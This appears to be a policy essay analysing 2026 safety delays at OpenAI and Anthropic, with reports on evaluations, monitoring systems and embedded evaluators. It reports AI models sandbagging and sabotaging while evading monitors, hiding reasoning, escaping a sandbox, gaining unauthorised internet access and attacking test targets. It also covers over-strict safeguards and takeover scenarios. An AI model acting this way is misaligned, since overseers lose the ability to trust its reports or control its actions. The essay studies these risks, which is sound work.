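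OpenAI spent part of August **finding out how dangerous Astra was**. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a preliminary judgement based on a few days of results and expert opinion.

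The later tests were more convincing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently published weaknesses in the software that web browsers use to run code. On this version, Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown weaknesses. In tests led by experts, it also took control of a computer through a well-protected browser just by having the browser open a prepared file.

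OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the model is Critical. The additional weeks of testing therefore confirmed the suspicion, and OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI might have imposed the same limits on suspicion alone, but it now had much better grounds for them. It also began reporting the two previously unknown weaknesses to the software's maintainers.

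**Securing the research systems** was slower. OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model. It also began to separate its networks so that someone who broke in at one point could not reach the internet from there alone. On 18 August, a significant amount of Astra's training and testing still had to be moved to the new systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so some of that work had apparently stopped too.

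OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before July, it had concentrated on internal deployment and the most advanced training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert is serious and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

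An agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, so this system works better against a slow attack than a fast one. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. It will need that extra computing power for as long as it runs the system, so some of what it built in August will keep slowing its research after the delay ends.

**Making Astra refuse harmful requests** produced the clearest numbers. In tests where attackers try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of requests that got through fell by about four-fifths.

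This is a big improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If someone makes ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation gives more than 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and a stricter setting for users it considers risky. The example mainly shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone for a model this capable.

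**Tests of Astra's own behaviour** were partly inspired by the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and placed a tempting target nearby, such as part of the security system around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers' versions have, tried to get into the target in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

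A result of zero doesn't rule out a rare fault, which a short series of tests can easily miss. A true rate of 3% would still be plausible after 100 clean tests, as would a rate of 0.3% after 1,000. *Path to Astra* gives the percentages but not the number of tests. Astra may also have recognised the situation, since the test imitated an incident that was being widely discussed in the field.

OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks of the kind its staff give to coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many warnings for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks were more like ordinary work than the tests with tempting targets, and the improvement was much smaller than in those tests.

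None of these figures measures what the delay achieved. As it did with GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI compared the new model with an older one, but the useful comparison would be between Astra on 7 August and Astra on 3 September. The company attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the pretraining data. The improvement from those changes must have existed before August. The delay gave OpenAI time to verify it and perhaps add to it, but the published results don't distinguish earlier gains from any made during the delay.

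One result was worse than for Astra's predecessor. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being noticed, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI points out that Astra did this under instruction and was otherwise less likely to break security rules. Still, the company spent much of the summer extending a system that reads chains of thought, and then released a model whose chain of thought is a less reliable guide to its behaviour. It discovered this problem during the four weeks but did not solve it.

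OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got access on 3 September, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It planned to adjust them after release, which suggests that it preferred releasing an overly restrictive model to delaying longer.

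Testing also continued. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in the change log of Astra's system card that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. It also corrected the model's scores on a health test, which were wrong because of an incorrect setting. Staff can improve tests like these without holding back the model, but customers had then been using Astra for almost three weeks before the new results appeared.

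### GPT-6.1 Astra: the tests stop a release

OpenAI was much less satisfied with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, it said that it was holding the model back because of concerns among its researchers, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

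Persistence is hard to correct because customers want it. An agent that looks for another route when a web page fails to load is more useful than one that gives up. The same behaviour is dangerous when the obstacle is a security rule. Training a model to stop more often could prevent some unauthorised actions but also make it worse at its job, so engineers have to teach it to distinguish security rules from ordinary obstacles.

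This is the best example from 2026 of testing that changed a decision. OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to release after its staff found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI published each larger version of GPT-2 even when the research gave reasons for caution. Beaumont's report gives no new release date and no test scores, and without the scores outsiders can't tell whether the model narrowly missed a fixed standard or did so badly that any developer would have stopped.

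The case also suggests that safety gains may not last from one version to the next. On 1 September, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date and particularly praised how well it stayed within its authorised limits. Less than four weeks later, Astra's successor had a problem staying within its own limits. A developer that spends a delay improving one model may have to repeat some of that work after further training.

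The August safeguards also partly failed. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that OpenAI again delayed training of its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security measures and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. It promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

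The August work had been intended largely to prevent unauthorised internet access. OpenAI had only started to introduce the new network controls by then, and it's unclear whether they covered the system in question. If they did not, a longer pause might have helped by giving engineers time to finish. If they did, the controls were inadequate, and more time would have helped only if someone had found the flaw.

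### Anthropic's three measures of November 2026

The news reports that merged the three delays Amodei described on 30 November obscured how different they are.

| Measure | What it applies to | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining | The next frontier model, which does not exist yet | January at the earliest |
| Pause in general release | New frontier models | When the misuse classifiers are good enough |
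| Limited internal deployment | One frontier model that Amodei did not name | Not stated |

**The later start to pretraining** is the only 2026 delay with a stated length. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve "the quality of its alignment". Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

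Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security indefinitely, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. They came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). A hundred people working for six weeks provide 600 weeks of work. If each needs two weeks to learn the new job, 400 weeks remain, about as much as eight people do in a year.

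The transfer and the delay probably made each other easier. Engineers who prepare a pretraining run have less to do when the company postpones it, so moving them is less disruptive. Their absence also makes it harder to start the run early. The transfer gives more reason to expect extra safety work than there was in many earlier cases, where nobody outside the developer knows whether any staff changed jobs.

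Developers have plenty to work on besides the 18,000 security repairs and the restricted computing clusters described earlier. Mathur reports that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into similarly secure systems to protect its methods. It is also improving its training environments and pretraining data. Before adopting a major new training method, it checks whether the method would make a model less safe or harder to monitor. The period before pretraining is a good time for these checks, because changing the method later could mean training the model again.

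Amodei said the 18,000 repairs were typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. If he is right, the number reflects how good AI has become at finding faults at least as much as how carefully Anthropic used its time, and other developers presumably have thousands of similar faults to repair.

Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale research toward more capable models continues and will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. If the company recovers two of the six weeks, for example, the next model will arrive four weeks later than planned. Security engineers would still get all six weeks before there are any weights to steal, but governments and software maintainers would gain only four weeks before the model arrives.

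According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay postpones as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025. Safety staff still get only six weeks, though, and they get twice as much done as they would have in 2025 only if AI has sped up their work by the same amount.

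The delay will continue if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. Rojas reports that by 3 December the company had not named the model or said when pretraining would start. The record so far covers only the work Anthropic has announced, and results will not be available before the company decides whether to begin pretraining.

**The pause in general release** is less clear. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently" paused the release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. This had pushed back some launches. Yet Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before his essay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions both the pause and the recent updates to these model families but does not reconcile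 them.

There are at least three possible explanations. Anthropic may have started the pause after 9 November. The two models may have been among the launches it pushed back, in which case their delay had already ended. Or Anthropic may not count an update to an existing model as a new frontier model. If so, the company could keep releasing better models, and customers might hardly notice the pause.

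The reason for this pause is more specific than those for the other two measures. Outsiders could check it if Anthropic published how many attacks its classifiers blocked, and what share of harmless requests they refused, before and after the pause. In 2025, its researchers published such figures for an earlier system, but Amodei's essay describes the standard only in general terms.

Amodei called the delays to commercial release and internal deployment "costly". Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day he published the essay, less than two weeks after the company went public. One day's trading can't measure lost sales, and investors may have been reacting to something else. But the rise makes it harder to accept without evidence that the cost was large, particularly as Amodei did not say which launches were delayed or by how long.

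**The limit on internal deployment** is the least documented of the three. Amodei did not disclose when Anthropic restricted the model, how many employees could still use it, or what the tests found in the meantime. The restriction could have barred the model from a few dangerous tasks for a week or kept it from most employees for months.

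## Can a delay make things worse?

A delay can do harm even if staff use the time well. While customers wait, the company may already be using the model internally, the public may not know what AI can now do, and rivals keep training their own models. Most objections to delays concern delaying general release. They apply much less to delaying the start of pretraining, when there is no model yet to steal, misuse or hide.

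### Dangers inside the company

METR argued in January 2025 that a model can cause harm before release through theft, misuse by employees or its own actions. More broadly, it objected that developers treat AI like an ordinary product. Carmakers crash-test a new car before selling it because the danger is mainly to the people who will ride in it. METR thinks powerful models are closer to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strict security long before anyone uses them.

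The incidents of 2026 support this. OpenAI had never meant to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests. Claude Mythos Preview escaped from its sandbox before Anthropic had announced it. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, a researcher found out from an unexpected email the model sent. Tech Trenches adds that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day it was announced, so apparently even a limited release can leak immediately, though using a model is not the same as having its weights.

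METR has since examined these dangers more directly. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 assesses what harm AI agents could do inside a company, why they might try, and what opportunities they would have. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review unpublished evidence.

But the delays did not cause any of these incidents, and thieves can steal the weights of a released model too. METR would keep the tests before release, but recommends that developers also test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, forecast what the next model will be able to do, and secure their existing weights before developing more powerful models. Anthropic's later pretraining and its limit on internal deployment are close to this advice. A delayed release adds to these risks mainly if a company or a government takes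 it as proof of caution and pays less attention to what happens inside the company.

### The argument for releasing sooner

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, tentatively advises developers not to delay public release unless they also slow development and internal deployment. Otherwise, the gap grows between the models a company uses internally and those the public knows about.

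The argument is about an AI takeover, in which a model seizes control of society, either for its own goals or for those of a few people. Suppose a company uses one AI internally to build a more capable one. If the new model is able and inclined to take over, it does so once it is released to the public. If not, the company uses it to build the next model, and the cycle repeats. The dangerous model's goals depend on the earlier model that did the research for it, so the decisive mistake happens inside the company before there is a dangerous model to withhold. Withholding each model until it passes its tests therefore comes too late to prevent that mistake, even though the takeover itself happens after a release.

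AI Futures Notes also gives reasons to doubt that anyone could withhold such a model for long. The model might appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to keep it private, or escape to other computers. Someone might steal and release the weights. Even if none of this happened, the developer would face strong pressure to use such a valuable system before a rival had one.

Delays also concentrate power, because the developer has abilities that nobody else has. Anthropic's Mythos was an early example. The blogger Zvi pointed out in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic could in theory have used the model's attacks itself. Anthropic instead gave access to defenders, but the roughly 50 partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase. A limited release can protect the public and still strengthen firms that were already very strong. Big Technology asked who benefits most when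 only companies that already dominate their industry have the best models.

A delay also keeps outsiders from seeing what models exist. METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026 covered three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, people who looked only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, but had otherwise continued at the old rate. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate, and that argument no longer held.

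METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that policymakers find it hard to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies. A legislator who relied on public models in October would have had an outdated picture.

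A delay also prevents safety researchers outside the company from studying the new model or using it to speed up their work. AI Futures Notes guesses that a limited release provides less than half the benefits of a public one.

The post applies all this to Mythos, which Anthropic's staff began using on 24 February. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it, because Mythos did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

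The best reply is about misuse, and the post accepts much of it. It says a delay is good for reducing misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and is probably bad in the long run. Most delays on record lasted weeks to months, and the post accepts that someone who cares only about misuse over that period might reasonably favour a delay.

Zvi thought that releasing Mythos to the public immediately would have given attackers previously unknown weaknesses in nearly all software, including every major operating system and browser. An attack that shuts down hospitals or banks can be terrible without being a global catastrophe, so Zvi and AI Futures Notes could both be right about how dangerous Mythos was. But the AI Futures Notes post sets a very high bar for keeping a model private, and a developer could reasonably wait a few months to prevent much smaller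 disasters.

Such protection lasts only until someone else has a comparable model. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class model in February, so defenders had a head start of at most about eight months.

Anthropic used Fable 5 and its classifiers to give the public most of Mythos's abilities without waiting for every maintainer to finish. The post's reasoning suggests that this approach works less well for hacking than for biology. Refusing to help with biological weapons hinders defenders little, but refusing to look for software weaknesses also stops people from finding those in their own software.

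AI Futures Notes says the biggest argument against its own position may be that public release can speed up the whole field. Rivals can use a public model for their research or train their own models on its answers (distillation). Anthropic tries to stop rivals from using Fable 5 for work on frontier models, but the post says only that such safeguards might reduce the problem.

The post is most convincing about laws. If a law requires safety work only before public release, as the post says California's SB 53 does, a company can put off that work by keeping its best model internal. Amodei's proposed law is better designed in this respect. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it would also require risk assessments when a developer starts to train a new frontier model and when staff start to use it, and the authorities could stop training or internal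 use as well as release.

### What developers learn from customers

Many developers favour iterative deployment, in which they release a model, look for harm, fix what they find, and keep a way to withdraw the model if the harm is serious. OpenAI said one reason it released GPT-4 when it did was to learn from its use. A delay postpones this learning, so some faults may go unfixed for longer.

The argument is strongest for faults so rare that testers will probably miss them. If customers send ten million requests, a fault that occurs once in a million requests should occur about ten times, but somebody still has to notice it. Anthropic requires Fable 5 users to let the company keep their data for 30 days, which gives its staff a chance to review it later.

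Customers do notice changes in a model's behavior. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, in March 2026 and mentioned this only in a notice inside the product. An AI director at the chipmaker AMD went through 6,852 sessions and found that the median length of the visible reasoning had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 600. Anthropic reversed the change in April. In May, an outside tracker found that Opus 4.7 had scored well below its usual 65% on a set of programming tasks for five days in a row.

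These were faults in quality, and the reduced reasoning came from a change that Anthropic made after release, so an earlier release could not have revealed it sooner. The public evidence for safety faults that only release revealed is weaker. OpenAI learned a lot about image descriptions from blind users, but during a limited release. Anthropic's own researchers discovered the weakness that Opus 4.5 showed when using programs on a screen, although customers had been using the model for weeks. The worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

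Engineers most clearly need real use to find out how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests. They can write harmless test questions before release, but they can't foresee everything customers will ask. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi estimated that Fable 5's safeguards interrupted about 5% of ordinary requests, including a range of biology questions. Delaying release to close a hole in a classifier may prevent an attack, but delaying it to make an overly strict classifier more lenient mostly postpones the information engineers need.

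### Customers wait and rivals catch up

Zvi found Fable 5 clearly better for his own work. Almost all its comments on one of his drafts were correct, and he started improving a browser extension again. These benefits are small, but delaying a popular model withholds them from many people. Amodei says he entered the field because he hoped AI would speed up medical research, so he presumably doesn't consider such losses trivial.

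However, customers can keep using the old model during a delay, so they miss only the new one's improvements. Some patients may still suffer if a delay holds up research on their disease, but six weeks is short compared with the years it takes to develop most drugs.

Losing a lead matters more for safety. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which other developers copy the leader's good practices because they want to attract the same staff and customers. He argues that this works best for a company in the lead, but concedes that it also works for one that is behind, and that a leading company speeds up the field. thezvi objects that the strategy makes others race toward superintelligence as well, and considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

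RogerDearnaley put numbers on Amodei's side of the argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when the careful developer builds it first, but only 60% when a rival does, stopping would be a bad bet for the careful developer.

A short delay lowers the careful developer's chance of being first but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose that chance falls from 50% to 40%, and that the chance of a good outcome is 80% if the careful developer is first and 60% if a rival is. Before the delay, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%. To get back to 70% after the delay, the developer needs to raise its 80% to 85%, since 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 60% = 70%. It could also break even if rivals copied its precautions and their 60% rose to a little over 63%.

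The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the main disagreement. A delay is worthwhile if the safety work makes the developer's own model sufficiently safer, or if rivals delay too. If neither happens, giving up the lead makes things worse. The calculation also depends on whether the developer is more careful than its rivals, and most developers probably believe they are.

### Slowing work on the next model

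Delaying a release may do little to slow AI development, because the developer can still use the withheld model to build its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) repeats Anthropic's claim that Claude writes more than 80% of the code it adds to its systems. METR estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR stressed that this figure was uncertain, and that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

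In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. But even a much smaller effect means that a developer can keep accelerating while its customers wait. It might accelerate more if it did research on the chips that would have served customers.

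Anthropic addresses this directly by waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen it over time.

The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human help, the successor builds another, and so on. Amodei sees a broad range between this and ordinary uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data. He wants people to have time to study each new model before it helps build the next. Freedom Bunker reports that he compared this to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

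Amodei proposes a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

Anthropic exempts work on safety, alignment and security from its own wait. This makes sense because the new model may be the best available tool for finding weaknesses or monitoring other models, and banning its use for this work could slow the research that the delay is for. But some research improves both safety and capability. If engineers use the new model to repair a training environment that rewarded cheating, the next model may become both more honest and better at its job. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides for itself whether such work is exempt.

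The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day delay is far too short. He supposes that AI is six generations away from the point where Anthropic can no longer control it. If each generation is delayed by 14 days, the total gain is 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than three months. He calls his assumptions optimistic. He assumes no progress during the delays, and he suspects that six generations may be a large overestimate.

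By the same calculation, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain about 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two Amodei asked for in September. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei responds to calls for a complete stop by saying that it would be infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

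Häggström's total is probably too high for AI development as it works today. During the 14 days, researchers can continue with the previous model, so the company loses only the extra help the new one would have given. If the old model is nearly as useful, a two-week wait may set research back by only a day or two. The wait would matter more if research depended heavily on the newest model, as it would in full recursive self-improvement.

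Anthropic's recent schedule also makes the difference between a 14-day and a 90-day wait larger than it looks. The company finished three internal models between July and October. If all three had counted as advances, a 14-day wait would often have ended before the next model was ready. With a 90-day wait, the company could have finished one or two newer models before it was allowed to use the first for capability research. Under the longer wait, its research tools would always have been a few months behind its best model.

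For models that can do nearly all AI research, AI Futures Notes instead favors releasing each model publicly before the company uses it for that research. The 14-day wait does not require this, but a company could do both by releasing the model during a longer wait. That would be sensible only if the safeguards against misuse were already good enough.

### What six weeks cost

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial" compared with the gaps between developers. He says US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

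| Comparison | Assumption | Cost of six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's Capabilities Index | 14 to 15 points a year | About 1.7 points |
| Length of task that a model can complete | Doubles every four months | A factor of about 1.27 |
| Lead over a US rival | Three months | 46% of the lead |
| Lead over Chinese models | 6 to 12 months | 12% to 23% of the lead |

The index combines many benchmarks into one score. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year, or about 1.6 to 1.7 points every six weeks. Applying this rate to Anthropic assumes that progress is steady and that the company improves at the same pace as the best models in the field. If it improved twice as fast, the gain over six weeks would be about 3.3 points. METR found that Anthropic's pace has doubled, but relative to the company's own past rather than the field,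 and METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its measure may also exaggerate the improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to check.

**Task length** means how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(1.38/4), or about 1.27, in six weeks. A developer delayed by six weeks would therefore have a model capable of tasks of just under eight hours on the date it would otherwise have had one capable of ten-hour tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a faster rate of about tenfold a year, which raises the factor to 1.30. It also forecasts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027. At the threefold yearly growth it gives for the period before 2024, the factor would be 1.13.

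Assuming a steady rate of progress can also be misleading. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of progress in the two months after Opus 4.6. A delay that postpones a jump like that leaves the company much further behind for six weeks than the average rate suggests, while hardly anyone may notice a delay that falls between jumps.

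The six-week delay looks largest when measured against Anthropic's lead over its rivals, because it is nearly half of 13 weeks. But this assumes that the lead is exactly three months, that rivals don't slow down, and that the next model arrives a full six weeks late. Anthropic expects to recover some of the time. If it recovered two weeks, it would lose 31% of the lead, and if a rival also lost four weeks to safety work, Anthropic's lead over that rival wouldn't shrink.

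Rivals did release models during the delays of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos. Amodei later said that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* reports a calculation by the technologist Ramez Naam that Mythos had put Claude only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models, though others dispute his method. Even so, Zvi thought Anthropic still had the lead in June. He considered Fable 5 the best public model when it came out that month, after Anthropic had held the model class back for about four months.

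OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn when Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models. Freedom Bunker counts four such releases between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last model ranked first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so its pretraining delay did not leave customers without new models either.

Google must have started work on Gemini 4 long before Anthropic postponed pretraining its own model, so these releases are poor evidence that the postponement helped a rival. How much harm the postponement did will be clear only when Anthropic's next model is ready, some time in 2027, and will depend on what Google and OpenAI have released by then.

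## Can outsiders check how the time was used?

A developer that delays a release for safety wants credit for it, but outsiders have mostly had to take its word for how staff used the time. The fullest public account is usually the system card. Developers write it to describe the model at release, so readers learn more about the model's abilities and remaining faults than about how staff spent the months before.

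### What readers can learn from a system card

Readers of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 can work out how little time outside testers had and read about many of the faults that testers found. It is harder to tell whether the model became safer in its last weeks. Anthropic's assessment of dangerous abilities uses the highest score from any snapshot, which doesn't show whether the last snapshot was safer than the first.

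OpenAI's publications on GPT-6 Astra are clearer about dates, and readers know roughly what staff did in August. But without results from before that work, outsiders can't calculate how much it improved Astra.

Staff time is even harder to trace. Anthropic's figures for the staff it moved to safety and security cover the whole company, so outsiders can't break them down by model or compare them with the number who would have worked on safety anyway.

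Outsiders may be unable to check even a repair that a developer reports. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) discusses a fault in GPT-5.5's safeguards that OpenAI said it had fixed. OpenAI said its red-teaming campaigns confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. UK AISI could not properly test that version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked. Delaying a release by a few days for such a check would be worthwhile, provided the developer gave the testers the version it was about to release.

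Sometimes customers get a model before its card is published. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without one. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish such reports for its most powerful new models. On 2 April it told the reporters that it had tested Gemini before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but a week later it had not published one. It also didn't answer their question about whether British or American government testers had examined the model.

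Without the card, outsiders had no good way during those weeks to tell whether Google had tested the model carefully or rushed it out. The missing card does not show that Google skipped any tests.

### Why full disclosure would not be proof

Even if a developer published a record of every date, fault and hour of work, readers could not see the model that customers would have received without the delay, so they would have to guess how much the delay had added.

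Comparing delayed models with models released on schedule doesn't solve this, because developers are more likely to delay a model that has problems. Suppose each delayed model has 20 serious faults on its planned release date and engineers repair 10 of them during the delay, while each model released on schedule has 5. The delayed models would still have twice as many faults at release, so someone comparing the two groups might conclude that delays are harmful, even though the delays halved the number of faults in the delayed models.

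The comparison can also overstate the benefit of delay. A careful developer may delay more of its models and also have stricter rules and better security engineers. Its models would then be safer than a rival's even without the delays. With so few delays on record, statistical analysis is unlikely to separate these effects.

Safety and product work also overlap, so a company that wants to justify a delay can count many hours of product work as safety work.

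The company also chooses which results to publish. If it runs 40 safety tests before and after a delay that changed nothing, and each score is equally likely to rise or fall by chance, about 20 scores will rise. A report containing only those 20 would mislead readers into thinking the delay had improved safety, even though every figure in it was accurate.

The best practical evidence would come from saving the whole system, including its misuse classifiers, on the planned release date. An outside tester could then run the same tests, unseen by the engineers, on both the saved system and the released one. This would measure how much the system improved during the delay, but not how quickly engineers would have fixed the same faults after an on-time release.

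### Counting late releases

Outsiders can measure one kind of delay without help from AI developers, which is how much later a model reaches some places than others. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, analysed 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of the releases reached the EU later than the US or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. The Claude 3 Opus web app, for example, reached the EU 71 days after the US, although software developers in both places could use the model at the same time.

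This method works because the US release shows when the company had a model ready for customers. When a developer delays a release worldwide, the only reference date is the one in its own plan, which outsiders rarely see.

The reasons for the delays were much harder to establish than the dates. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 late or missing releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. Nine others seemed to have a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period.

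A regional delay usually involves a model that customers elsewhere already have, so these percentages are weak evidence about why developers delay a model worldwide. They do show that outsiders can learn little from a release date alone. For example, a European who counted the 71 days could not tell from the count whether anyone at Anthropic had spent any of that time on safety.

### Evaluators inside the companies

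An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer with access like an employee's. They could examine staff assignments, lists of faults and test records that never appear in a system card. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six people from METR have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

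OpenAI named four assessors a month later: Apollo, METR, and the research companies Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team also has six people, so it is the easiest to compare with METR's team at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice |
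| **Contact with staff** | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others |
| **What the company withholds** | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

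Both evaluators can tell the public about redactions. METR can say whether it considers them justified, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions. Apollo's announcement, quoted by thezvi, describes an extra restriction. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

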